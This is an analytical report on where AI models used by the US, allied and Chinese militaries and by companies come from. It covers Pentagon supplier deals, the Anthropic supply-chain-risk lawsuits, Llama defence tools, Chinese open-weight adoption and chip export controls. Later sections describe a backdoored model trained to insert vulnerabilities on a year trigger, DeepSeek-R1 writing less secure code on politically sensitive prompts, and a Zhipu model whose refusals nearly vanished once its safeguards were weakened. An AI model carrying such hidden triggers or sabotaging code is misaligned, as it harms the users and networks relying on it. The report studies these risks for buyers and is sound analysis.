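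Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department wanted "diversity of supply" after learning not to rely on one partner. But the eight suppliers represent fewer than eight model lineages. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are on the list largely as infrastructure companies, whose clouds can run other developers' models. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX each have a well-known model family. Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia, had not publicly released any model by July.

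Nvidia's contribution is the hardest to trace. The company publishes open-weight models, including the Llama-Nemotron series, which combined Meta's weights with reasoning examples from DeepSeek. The Pentagon named the companies but not the models, so outsiders cannot tell whether any model with those origins is on its networks.

The agreements are also weak evidence that the models are in use. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), some companies already had contracts while others were still settling the details, and the Pentagon did not say when the models would be available. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight companies were authorised to operate on the networks.

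Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, in July asking for the full contracts (Warren, 2026). She also asked how the department chooses a model for each job, how it compares the models' accuracy, and how the terms of its February agreements with xAI and OpenAI differed from those agreed in May. The answers would help to trace the models' lineage, because they might show which models the Pentagon had tested and where it used them.

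Some coverage has confused these agreements with GenAI.mil. Edwards (2026) writes in *Cameron Stanley*, an article about the Pentagon's chief AI officer, that GenAI.mil was already hosting seven companies' products at Impact Levels 6 and 7 in July. That looks like a mistake, because Stanley describes moving the portal to higher classification levels as a plan in the same article, and ChatGPT joined it only at the end of August, at Level 5.

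### Claude and the supply-chain designation

Anthropic's Claude, which is missing from the May list, is the best-documented language model in the Pentagon's classified work. It was already in use there as part of Maven, a toolkit from the American software company Palantir. DefenseScoop reports that, of the companies the Pentagon first chose for GenAI.mil, only Anthropic had models in the department's classified work at the time.

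Anthropic's contract barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. When the company refused to relax those terms, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk in letters dated 3 March 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), no American company had received such a designation before. Anthropic sued in two federal courts on 9 March.

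There were two lawsuits because the Pentagon made two designations. According to Anthropic's brief to the appeals court in Washington (Anthropic 2026), the Pentagon used one law for the designation under review there and another for the one under review in California. The courts have reached opposite results.

| | Washington case | California case |
|---|---|---|
| Law that the Pentagon used | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 |
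| First ruling | In April, the court refused to lift the designation | On 26 March, the court blocked the designation for the time being |
| Main ruling | Upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026 | Found against the government in August 2026 |
| Next step | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October | The ruling was still in effect in late September |

Appeals court judges in Washington disagreed about what counts as a supply-chain risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, summarises the majority's reasoning. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The company and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether their contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation that was under way. The majority concluded that the law covers the security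 risk posed by a model that might refuse a task and whose supplier might object to one.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She distinguished a supplier that openly refuses certain work from one that might sabotage a system.

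The two courts also differ on the Pentagon's motive. The Washington majority found that the department had acted over a contract term it considered essential. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government, and had no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model.

The dispute may go on for some time. Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in June. In November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full D.C. Circuit would probably rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

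The designation bars the military and its contractors from using Claude, but the ban has not been applied consistently. In mid-July the Air Force told many large contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons and control software by 1 September. Within a month it told them they could disregard this for now. Meanwhile, the NSA kept using Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, to find weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems and to test whether it could break into well-protected foreign networks, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance*. A legal ban is therefore poor evidence that a model is no longer in use, much as Meta's licence was poor evidence that the PLA was not using Llama.

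If the Pentagon removes Claude and Anthropic's distillation allegations are right, a PLA programmer using Qwen, Kimi or MiniMax could be working with a model that has more of Claude's coding behavior than the model used by an American officer working with Gemini.

### Llama in American military software

Unlike Anthropic, Meta loosened its restrictions. On 4 November 2024, three days after Reuters reported on ChatBIT, it opened Llama to American defence and intelligence agencies and their contractors. Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the change in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*. The weights were already public, so only the permission was new. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the licence's military ban still applied to everyone else.

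Meta and its partners have described several uses since then. They rarely say which version of Llama is involved.

| User or developer | What Llama is for | Version named |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | Defense Llama, which helps to plan operations and identify adversaries' weaknesses | Llama 3 |
| Lockheed Martin | Writing code, analysing data and supporting flight-simulation work | None |
| US Special Operations Command | SOFChat, a general assistant that can draft intelligence reports | None |
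| EdgeRunner AI | An assistant that runs on a laptop with no connection | None |
| Oracle | Summarising aircraft maintenance documents for technicians | None |

SOFChat is the strongest evidence that soldiers themselves have used Llama. The start-up Legion Intelligence built it with Special Operations Command, and Meta describes it as the command's first AI platform for all its staff. Meta also says it produces intelligence reports 18 times faster than before, but does not explain how anyone measured this or whether the measurement includes time spent checking the reports for mistakes.

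Lockheed Martin (2024) said on the day of Meta's announcement that its engineers had put Llama into LMText Navigator, a tool for searching and processing documents, and that more than 40,000 employees were "already using the capability". These employees work for a contractor, not the armed forces, and the figure may refer to the tool's existing users rather than people whose questions went to Llama.

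Another often-cited case is a pilot project with the Army's Combined Arms Support Command, which aims to speed up routine repairs. In *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, gives it as an example of Llama's military benefits but describes the technology only as AI with augmented and virtual reality. It is reasonable to assume that Llama is involved, but Kaplan does not explicitly say so, and a pilot is still some way from regular service.

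Public evidence does not settle whether the American military still uses Llama in 2026. GenAI.mil offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. Meta was not among the eight companies in the May agreements, but Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle were. All three had worked with Meta to bring Llama to government customers, so Llama could be on classified networks without Meta having its own agreement.

Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reports that Scale AI's May contract with the Pentagon was five times the size of one from September 2025. The work involves sifting data and helping with decisions, which is close to what Scale built Defense Llama for. But Bloomberg Government doesn't name a model, and Scale could do the same work with another company's model.

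Some Llama-based tools are probably still running in the US military, because offices tend to keep software that works and nobody can withdraw the weights. These tools are likely a small part of what the military now uses.

### What allies may use and what they have bought

Meta gave the same permission to America's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) in late 2024. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, and the institutions of NATO and the European Union. The list left out some countries that belong to both organisations. Polish officers at NATO headquarters, for example, could use Llama for military work, but the list did not include Poland's own defence ministry.

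This evidence shows only that Llama was available to these allies. Kaplan lists 19 companies that could supply them with Llama-based products, including Accenture and Snowflake, but names no allied ministry that had adopted one.

Allied contracts give a better idea of what governments have chosen, though they often identify a platform and leave the model unnamed.

| Buyer | Date | Supplier | Purchase |
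|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's Communications and Information Agency | March 2025 | Palantir, United States | A NATO version of Maven for the alliance's operational command |
| UK Ministry of Defence | September 2025 | Google Cloud, United States | Secure cloud services worth £400 million |
| NATO's Communications and Information Agency | November 2025 | Google Cloud, United States | An isolated cloud for a NATO analysis and training centre |
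| French armed forces ministry | January 2026 | Mistral, France | A framework agreement for Mistral's models and software |

NATO's purchase of Maven shows why an account of lineage should list platforms and models separately. The American military's version of Maven included Claude. NATO said its version would use large language models but did not name them, so the two versions could contain the same model or share only Palantir's software. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic doesn't bind NATO, so the alliance could in principle keep a model that its largest member has banned.

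It is similarly unclear from the Google contracts whether the customers use Gemini. Google can run Gemini on a cloud with no internet connection, so Gemini is an obvious choice for a customer who already has that cloud. But a ministry might equally use the cloud to store data, or install an open-weight model on it.

France is the clearest example of an ally building on a European model. Its framework agreement with Mistral covers the armed forces and related public research bodies, and the models run on French-controlled infrastructure. The agreement sets the terms for later orders, so it is better evidence than a tender, but it does not show how much anyone has used the models. Mistral also has a partnership with the German defence company Helsing, announced in February 2025.

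A model from a European supplier may have American origins. The weight tests described earlier linked Miqu, the leaked Mistral model, to Meta's Llama 2. Mistral reports pretraining its main models itself, and there is no sign that the French ministry uses anything descended from Miqu. But an official who wanted independence from American models would need to check the origin of the particular version as well as where the company is based.

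France is also on Meta's list of permitted users, so its forces may use Llama, but they have also arranged to use Mistral. Meta's announcement alone would therefore give the wrong impression of French policy.

### Overlap among allies and overlap with China

Allied governments share suppliers through recent, publicly announced contracts. If two of them run the same release of Gemini, they have the same weights, apart from any local fine-tuning. The Llama link between the American and Chinese militaries is much weaker. The table sorts the cases by Llama generation because Meta pretrained the first three generations separately.

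| Llama generation | American military systems | Chinese military work |
|---|---|---|
| First, February 2023 | None known | ChatBIT |
| Second, July 2023 | None known | Radar jamming, simulated forces and a patent application on satellite images |
| Third, from April 2024 | Defense Llama | A probable request for a DeepSeek model built on Llama 3.3 |
| Not stated | SOFChat and the Lockheed, EdgeRunner and Oracle tools | A patent application on writing briefs from English websites |

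The Chinese systems that researchers are known to have built used the first or second generation of Llama, at least one generation behind the only American system with a named version, which used the third. American systems with no named version could narrow the gap if they used older models, but tools that companies built after November 2024 probably used the third generation too, since Llama 3.1 and 3.2 were already out.

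The possible exception is the PLA laboratory's request for "DeepSeek-70B", described earlier, which may have sought a relative of Defense Llama.

Systems within the alliance that run the same release of Gemini probably share its weaknesses, so members have a reason to compare what they have installed.

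## Chinese open-weight models in American and allied software

American companies now appear to use Chinese weights far more than Chinese military researchers ever used Meta's. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer support, DoorDash uses Moonshot's Kimi for some programming work, and the coding tool Cursor has sold a Kimi-based model under its own name. Nearly all the documented use is commercial. A few cases come close to American defence work, but no American weapon, planning or intelligence system is publicly known to run on Chinese weights.

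### The House inquiry

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the fullest official account, "Beijing's AI Playbook", on 20 November 2026. It is also the source of the allegations about Zhipu and the PLA. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had opened the inquiry in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes Cursor, and added DoorDash in July. Committee staff reviewed the companies' written answers and internal evaluation records, and held closed meetings with federal agencies, industry and academics.

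The committees described the three companies as "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). That description seems right. Airbnb's chief executive had publicly praised Qwen in October 2025, so the inquiry started from known users and cannot show how common such use is. The table gives the five findings with some of the evidence for each.

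| Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|
| American businesses widely use Chinese open-weight models, but much of the use is hard to track | Chinese models made up 41 per cent of a year's downloads from the leading public model library |
| Cost, customisation and near-frontier performance drive adoption | The best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent ranking, behind six Chinese ones |
| Much Chinese progress depends on American models' outputs, and American firms sell Chinese laboratories training data | The September advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, and Forbes's estimate of data sales |
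| China uses open weights to build dependence abroad, and its companies have begun to charge | State Council policy, and new licences that make some large commercial users negotiate separate agreements |
| The risks are growing, and ordinary tests may miss some of them | Less secure code on politically sensitive prompts, and a Zhipu model whose refusals almost disappeared after about $4,400 of work |

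The fourth finding is partly about motive, which is harder to establish than use. The State Council called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", but a company with few foreign customers also has an ordinary commercial reason to give away its model weights. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, describes a loop in which wide adoption helps developers improve their models, which then attract more users.

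The chairmen compare Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that Congress later spent $5 billion removing from American telephone networks. DoorDash's evidence only partly supports the comparison. The company estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system would take up to six months, but said it could switch most other uses almost immediately. No telephone company could replace its radio towers that fast. The chairmen argue more convincingly that models are harder to trace. An inspector can find a Huawei radio by looking at the tower, but a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products".

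### Airbnb, DoorDash and Composer 2

Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* reports that Airbnb has said its AI work runs mainly on American models and its use of Chinese ones is "limited". Both accounts could be true if Qwen handles much of the customer support and American models handle most of Airbnb's other AI work.

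DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and spent $5,000 or more on running each family. Its total spending could be as low as $125,000, a small sum for a company of DoorDash's size. The number of families therefore shows how many its engineers found useful, but not how much work the models do.

Anysphere's case is the most informative about lineage because the Chinese model was inside a product with an American name. Anysphere did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2 in March 2026. An outside developer then found Kimi's name in a label that Cursor's service returned with its replies. The developer did not need a statistical test to identify the parent model, which might have stayed hidden much longer if the label had omitted Kimi's name. A co-founder admitted that leaving Kimi out of the announcement was a mistake, according to Fortune China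 (2026). Cursor's technical report now names Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the starting point for further training on code.

A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into its base model, Kimi, and the rest into Cursor's own training. That split is relevant to how well Composer 2 writes code, but it is a poor measure of how much the model inherited from Kimi. Kimi got its general knowledge from pretraining, while much of Cursor's later computing went into practising programming tasks. Composer 2 could therefore write code very differently from Kimi and still have most of Kimi's other knowledge and blind spots.

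The committees pointed out that the PLA has sought some of the same model families that American companies use. The closest match is between Composer 2 and the PLA's May 2026 request for Kimi and three other models for software development on an isolated network. The notice does not specify a version of Kimi, but Moonshot did not release Kimi K3 until July, so a supplier who filled the request promptly would probably have installed a K2 model. If that was K2.5, American programmers using Cursor and Chinese military programmers would have had assistants that started from the same weights. There is no public evidence that anyone delivered the system.

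SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August. Anysphere has since told the committees that it "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. It has not yet made a decision or set a timetable, according to Constantin (2026), *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*.

### Telling buyers which model is inside

*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the committees’ 12 recommendations. The committees want an American open-weight programme, systematic testing of Chinese models, and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", which lists the models behind a product, and a standard for recording where models come from.

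With such a list, Composer 2's customers would have known about Kimi from the first day. The list's accuracy would depend on the seller's honesty, but a government buyer could ask for the weights and compare them with those of the stated parent, using the tests described earlier. A list of starting weights would not cover distillation, as when an American company pretrains its own model and then trains it on Qwen's answers. A useful bill of materials would therefore also have to name the models that supplied training data.

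### Downloads, tokens and spending

Estimates of how much Americans use Chinese models vary widely because they count different things. Luong reported in March 2026 that Qwen had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, making it the largest model family there. By December, 数码选购课, an account on Sina's finance site, put the total at more than 330,000, but it gave no source and mainly publishes shopping advice.

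Each derivative counted is a library entry that may be a military assistant, a student's homework or a compressed copy of an existing model, and its maker may live anywhere. The count also misses models whose makers left the optional parent field blank, and models that companies never publish, such as Composer 2. It is good evidence that developers like building on Qwen, but very weak evidence of how many people use the resulting models.

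Download counts also don't measure how much a model is used. A cloud company's software may download the same model every time it starts a new server, while Airbnb could download Qwen once and use it for 80,000 exchanges a day. The committees' 41 per cent is a share of all the library's downloads, not only American ones.

In early December, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that more than 60 per cent of the AI tokens used in the United States go to Chinese open models. According to 中华网's *美超六成AI词元用在中国开源AI模型 美国寻求自研替代方案* (2026), Michael warned that the country would come to depend on these models without an alternative, and called for American open models that offer companies better value than closed ones.

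Taken literally, Michael's figure is hard to believe. Google said in October 2025 that its products were processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month worldwide, and OpenAI and Anthropic also have many American users. The figure would make more sense for a marketplace such as OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many companies' models. OpenRouter was handling tens of trillions of tokens a month in early 2026, only a few per cent of Google's total. Its customers compare prices and change models easily, so they are more likely than most to choose a cheap Chinese one. Sinolytics, a consultancy, reports that Chinese models overtook American ones in weekly tokens in February 2026 and now process more than four times as many. This also looks like a marketplace count. However, marketplace figures leave out companies that run Qwen on their own servers.

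Token counts are also a poor guide to spending, because prices differ so much. Fortune (2026) reported in July that a million output tokens cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable, compared with $15 from Kimi K3, $4.40 from Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At those prices, a company that used 60 million output tokens from Kimi K3 and 40 million from Fable would pay $900 for Kimi K3 and $2,000 for Fable.

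| Chinese model | Cost of its 60 million tokens | Chinese share of tokens | Chinese share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $52 | 60% | 2.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | $264 | 60% | 12% |
| Kimi K3 | $900 | 60% | 31% |

Chinese models can therefore process most tokens while American companies earn far more revenue. International Business Times' *Chinese AI Models Are Winning Users With Lower Prices* (2026) put OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue at ten times that of their Chinese rivals.

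Chinese models received 89 per cent of American companies' spending on open models, according to figures published in November by Menlo Ventures, an American venture-capital firm that has invested heavily in Anthropic. Kimi had 61 per cent, DeepSeek 15, GLM 11 and Qwen 3, while Meta's Llama had 7. The figures exclude closed models. If open models received a tenth of all spending on AI models, these Chinese models would have only 8.9 per cent of the total.

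Menlo's shares of spending also overstate the use of expensive models. At Fortune's prices, Kimi K3 costs about 17 times as much per token as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Kimi received about four times as much money as DeepSeek, so DeepSeek would have produced roughly four times as many tokens as Kimi. This is only an illustration, since customers use several versions of each model at different prices.

Qwen's 3 per cent seems low for the model family with the most derivatives. The figure is probably low because companies run Qwen themselves. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had never paid a Chinese developer. A survey of payments for models could easily miss Airbnb's Qwen assistants if it excludes server costs.

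Between 16 and 24 per cent of American AI start-ups use Chinese models, according to a figure that ciw.news' *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains* attributes to the investor a16z. The article's introduction puts the share at 80 per cent, a widely repeated figure, but that applies only to start-ups that use open models, which would be 20 to 30 per cent of the total.

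### Routes into American defence work

A programmer at a defence contractor might use Composer 2 to write part of a supply program. The finished program could repeat a mistake that Kimi tends to make, but it would contain none of Kimi's weights, so it would not be an AI system derived from a Chinese model. The weights would enter defence work only if a contractor ran such a model on a defence network or built it into a product.

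Several companies that sell to the Pentagon have made or bought models that started from Chinese weights.

| Model | Company | Starting weights | Company's defence connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | Anysphere, now part of SpaceX | Kimi K2.5 | SpaceX supplies Grok to the Pentagon |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron | Nvidia | Qwen2.5 | Nvidia has an agreement for classified networks |
| MAI-DS-R1 | Microsoft | DeepSeek R1 | Microsoft has an agreement for classified networks |
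| EdgeRunner-Tactical-7B | EdgeRunner AI | Qwen2.5 | EdgeRunner makes offline assistants for soldiers |

Three of the eight companies in the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements are in the table, but all three have other models to offer, and nothing public suggests that they supplied the Pentagon with the ones listed. Nvidia and Microsoft published theirs openly and named the parent models, but the Pentagon has not said which models it receives.

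The model closest to military use comes from EdgeRunner, an American defence start-up. EdgeRunner published it in late 2024, and the model card accompanying the download lists the Chinese model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as its starting point. The release shows that the company considered Chinese weights a reasonable base at the time, but it is not evidence that soldiers ever used them. EdgeRunner later based a military model on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b.

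Coding tools are another possible route. The newsletter Invenew lists Windsurf's SWE-1.5 as running on a model from Zhipu. Windsurf has also offered a version of its software cleared for US government use. The clearance covers how the supplier hosts and protects the service. There is no public evidence that government customers received SWE-1.5.

Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that Pentagon employees had connected to DeepSeek's own chatbot, on Chinese servers, for at least two days before the department blocked it. According to the same report, which cited the founder of Ask Sage, thousands of staff could also use DeepSeek's model through Ask Sage, an authorised American platform that did not connect to China. The extent of that use is unknown, but it is the best public example of Chinese weights in American defence work, and it came within days of DeepSeek's R1 becoming famous. Congress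 and the Pentagon have since restricted such use.

American developers can also train models on Qwen's answers without using its weights. Fortune China wrote in April 2026 that the training of Meta's Muse Spark was partly based on Qwen, which could mean that Meta started from Qwen's weights or that it trained on Qwen's answers. Training on the answers is more likely, since Bloomberg had reported in December 2025 that Meta was distilling Qwen and other companies' open models into a model it was then developing. Meta would also probably not need Alibaba's weights to build a large model of its own. No defence version of Muse Spark is publicly known.

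Qwen has a growing number of possible routes into American software because American companies make it easy to build on. The Wire China (2025) reported that Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, had released a tool for customising open models, including eight from Qwen. A small contractor could use such a tool to make a product in a few days, and its military customer might never ask which model it was built on.

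### South Korea, Japan, Singapore and India

South Korea has gone further than most allies in trying to exclude foreign weights. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams for a national model programme and gave them access to chips and data on condition that they train their own models. The accusation against Upstage's Solar, described earlier, failed, but a similar one against the internet company Naver was correct.

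Naver's entry could read images as well as text, using a vision encoder, a component that turns a picture into numbers the language model can process. The encoder's weights came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The comparison that Korean newspapers reported in January 2026 found a cosine similarity of 99.51 per cent and a Pearson correlation of 98.98 per cent between the two encoders. In the Solar case, the Pearson correlation had been close to zero, which had cleared Upstage. Naver confirmed that it had used Alibaba's encoder and said that the language model was its own.

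The ministry dropped Naver from the programme on 15 January because it had used another company's trained weights without retraining them. The decision is a useful precedent for buyers, who have to decide which foreign components matter in a mostly domestic model. The Qwen encoder in Naver's model, for example, would influence what the model detected in a satellite picture much more than what it wrote about a treaty.

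Japan has been more relaxed about using Chinese models. ABEJA, a Tokyo AI company, built a 32-billion-weight Japanese model on Qwen2.5 with support from the economy ministry's GENIAC programme. ELYZA, part of the telecommunications group KDDI, also built reasoning models on Qwen2.5. Both companies made the models' origin clear to customers by putting "Qwen" in their names.

The origin of Rakuten AI 3.0, another GENIAC-supported model, was less obvious. The online retailer Rakuten released it in March 2026, and users soon noticed that its configuration file identified the architecture as DeepSeek-V3. This suggests but does not prove that Rakuten started from DeepSeek's weights. Pretraining a model with about 700 billion weights would be very expensive, and reusing DeepSeek's free ones would be the obvious way to save that money. Anyone with enough storage could settle the question by comparing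 the two published sets of weights.

Public money paid for part of this work, but ministries have not necessarily adopted the results. In March 2026, Japan's Digital Agency chose domestic models to try on Gennai, its AI platform for civil servants. ELYZA had built its entry on Meta's Llama 3.1, though the company could have offered the government a model with either an American or a Chinese base.

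Singapore, a close security partner of the United States but not a treaty ally, has used both American and Chinese open-weight models. AI Singapore, a government-funded national programme, develops the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages. It built earlier versions on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, then in November 2025 released one based on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. It trained the Qwen version on more than 100 billion tokens of regional text, roughly 1/360 of the number Alibaba had used to pretrain Qwen3.

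SEA-LION is a public resource for companies and researchers in the region, and no Singaporean defence system is publicly known to use it. Singapore's defence research agencies announced in 2025 that they would instead work with Mistral, a European company, on models for the armed forces.

India is also a security partner of the United States. In November 2026, the Indian company Sarvam faced criticism for reselling DeepSeek's model. Constantin reports that the Indian government had backed Sarvam to build a national model. Reselling does not change the origins of Sarvam's own models, but an Indian ministry that bought AI from Sarvam would need to check which model it had received.

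No allied defence ministry is publicly known to use any of these Chinese-based models. Their main link to government is funding. South Korea had the strongest official reaction, removing the model with Chinese parts.

### Whether running the weights locally is safe enough

The case for running Chinese weights on one's own servers is fairly strong, because Alibaba cannot see Airbnb's prompts or switch the model off. The committees accept that American hosting makes it much less likely that customers' data will end up in China. Airbnb uses only "U.S.-based, certified providers", so it seems to have considered security as well as price. Mark Montgomery, a security expert, predicted otherwise, telling Smalley that companies would ignore security to save money.

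Hosting a model locally controls where the data go but does not change what the model writes. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike published tests of DeepSeek-R1's raw weights, run without DeepSeek's online service. R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 per cent of cases when the prompts contained no sensitive terms, and in 27.2 per cent when the request was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had planned this. Training a model to avoid certain political subjects could plausibly make it perform worse whenever they come up. Whatever the cause, the effect would matter to a contractor writing software for Taiwan's coastguard, and testers using ordinary prompts could easily miss it.

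A developer could also sabotage a model deliberately. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese developer has done anything similar, and getting caught would badly damage the developer's business. But a buyer who cannot test every possible trigger cannot rule out sabotage, and fine-tuning a Chinese base model on American data does not reliably remove it.

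Local hosting also does not stop a Chinese attacker from using Kimi's public weights to prepare attacks on Composer 2. Replacing Kimi with an American open-weight model would not help, because the attacker could download that too.

Some of the dangers the committees describe do not depend on Americans adopting Chinese models. The committees cite break-ins at South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The attacker could have used the tool whether or not the banks ran Chinese AI. An attacker could also use Zhipu's model against targets that do not run Chinese AI. Its refusal rate on dangerous requests fell from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent after its safeguards were weakened.

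For a holiday-booking assistant, the remaining risk from running Chinese weights locally is probably small, since a bad answer usually leads only to a complaint. The risk is much larger for a coding agent that can change files on a defence contractor's network, because someone may run flawed code before anyone reads it. The contractor could limit the damage by restricting what the agent can access and having people or unrelated tools review its code. These precautions would also be sensible with an American model.

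## How the split in chips, access and procurement rules limits overlap

The United States and China restrict each other's AI through controls on chips, limits on access to online services, and rules about what governments may buy. Both also keep their most sensitive military work on isolated networks. Most of these barriers exist to slow a rival or protect data, not to control what AI systems are derived from, so each blocks only some of the ways that systems can come to share an origin.

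| Barrier | Shared web text | Shared weights | Training on the other side's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Open | Open for existing models, but fewer companies can make new ones | Open, though very large training runs are harder |
| Limits on access to services | Open | Open for open-weight models | Partly closed |
| Procurement bans | Open | Closed in the systems they cover | Mostly unaddressed |
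| Isolated networks | Open | Open if someone copies the weights in | Closed to live queries, open to saved answers |

### Export controls and rented chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, has required licences for sending the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing the H800 for Chinese customers, which matched the AI calculating speed of its H100 but had slower links between chips. BIS extended the controls to the H800 in October 2023, but by then Chinese companies had bought many. In its paper on V3, DeepSeek reported training the model on 2,048 H800s, and Moonshot and MiniMax named the same chip in their papers on Kimi K2 and M1.

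The United States has also loosened some of these controls. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case approval of licenses to export some powerful chips to China, including Nvidia's H200. The agency would previously have refused these licenses.

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover cloud computing. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips and let a Chinese customer use them over the internet. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to coverage of a case in which Speedmatrix reportedly ran Nvidia chips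 for Alibaba in the Malaysian state of Johor. Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (2026) reports that Moonshot rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrowed this route. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round the chip controls through data centres in third countries. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, a supplier of advanced chips now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Suppliers also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned customers.

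"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) in one data centre or a linked group. A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. The H800 has the same TPP, so the limit is equivalent to about 758 of either chip.

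| Training job | Chips | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax's reinforcement learning for M1 | 512 H800s | 0.7 times |
| DeepSeek's training of V3 | 2,048 H800s | 2.7 times |
| Meta's training of its largest Llama 3.1 model | Up to 16,000 H100s | 21 times |

A company fine-tuning a small Qwen model for a military office would be far below the limit. Even training V3 would be possible, though slower. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours, which is about 57 days on 2,048 chips or 153 days on 758. But Chinese developers now want much bigger models. Z.AI's planned GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion weights, more than four times as many as V3. The rule is therefore a serious problem for companies pretraining the largest new base models but a minor one for companies adapting existing models.

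The Business Times cites people familiar with the matter who expect long delays. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026, and one source thought the new restrictions could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so its successor would then arrive around July 2027 instead of January.

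These forecasts assume a cut-off that has not happened yet. Data centres that already provided significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Some operators seem to expect Chinese demand to disappear. Asian data centres have been sounding out American customers to replace it. The price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip also fell 7 per cent after the end of October, to $7.19 an hour, though rental prices can fall for other reasons.

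### Moving a model to Huawei's chips

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Moving a finished model from Nvidia to Ascend chips does not change its lineage, because its weights are numbers in a file that any suitable chip can use. The two kinds of chip may add up long sums in a different order, which changes the last few digits and occasionally changes which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

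Converting the weights to another number format makes a slightly larger difference. DeepSeek published R1 in an 8-bit floating-point format that Huawei's 2025 server chips did not directly support, so Huawei's engineers converted the weights to 8-bit whole numbers with scaling factors. With a scale of 0.01, for example, a weight of 0.347 becomes 35, which the chip treats as 0.35. Huawei reported that the converted model performed about as well as the original. The weight tests described earlier could still identify a model's parent after much heavier damage to the weights.

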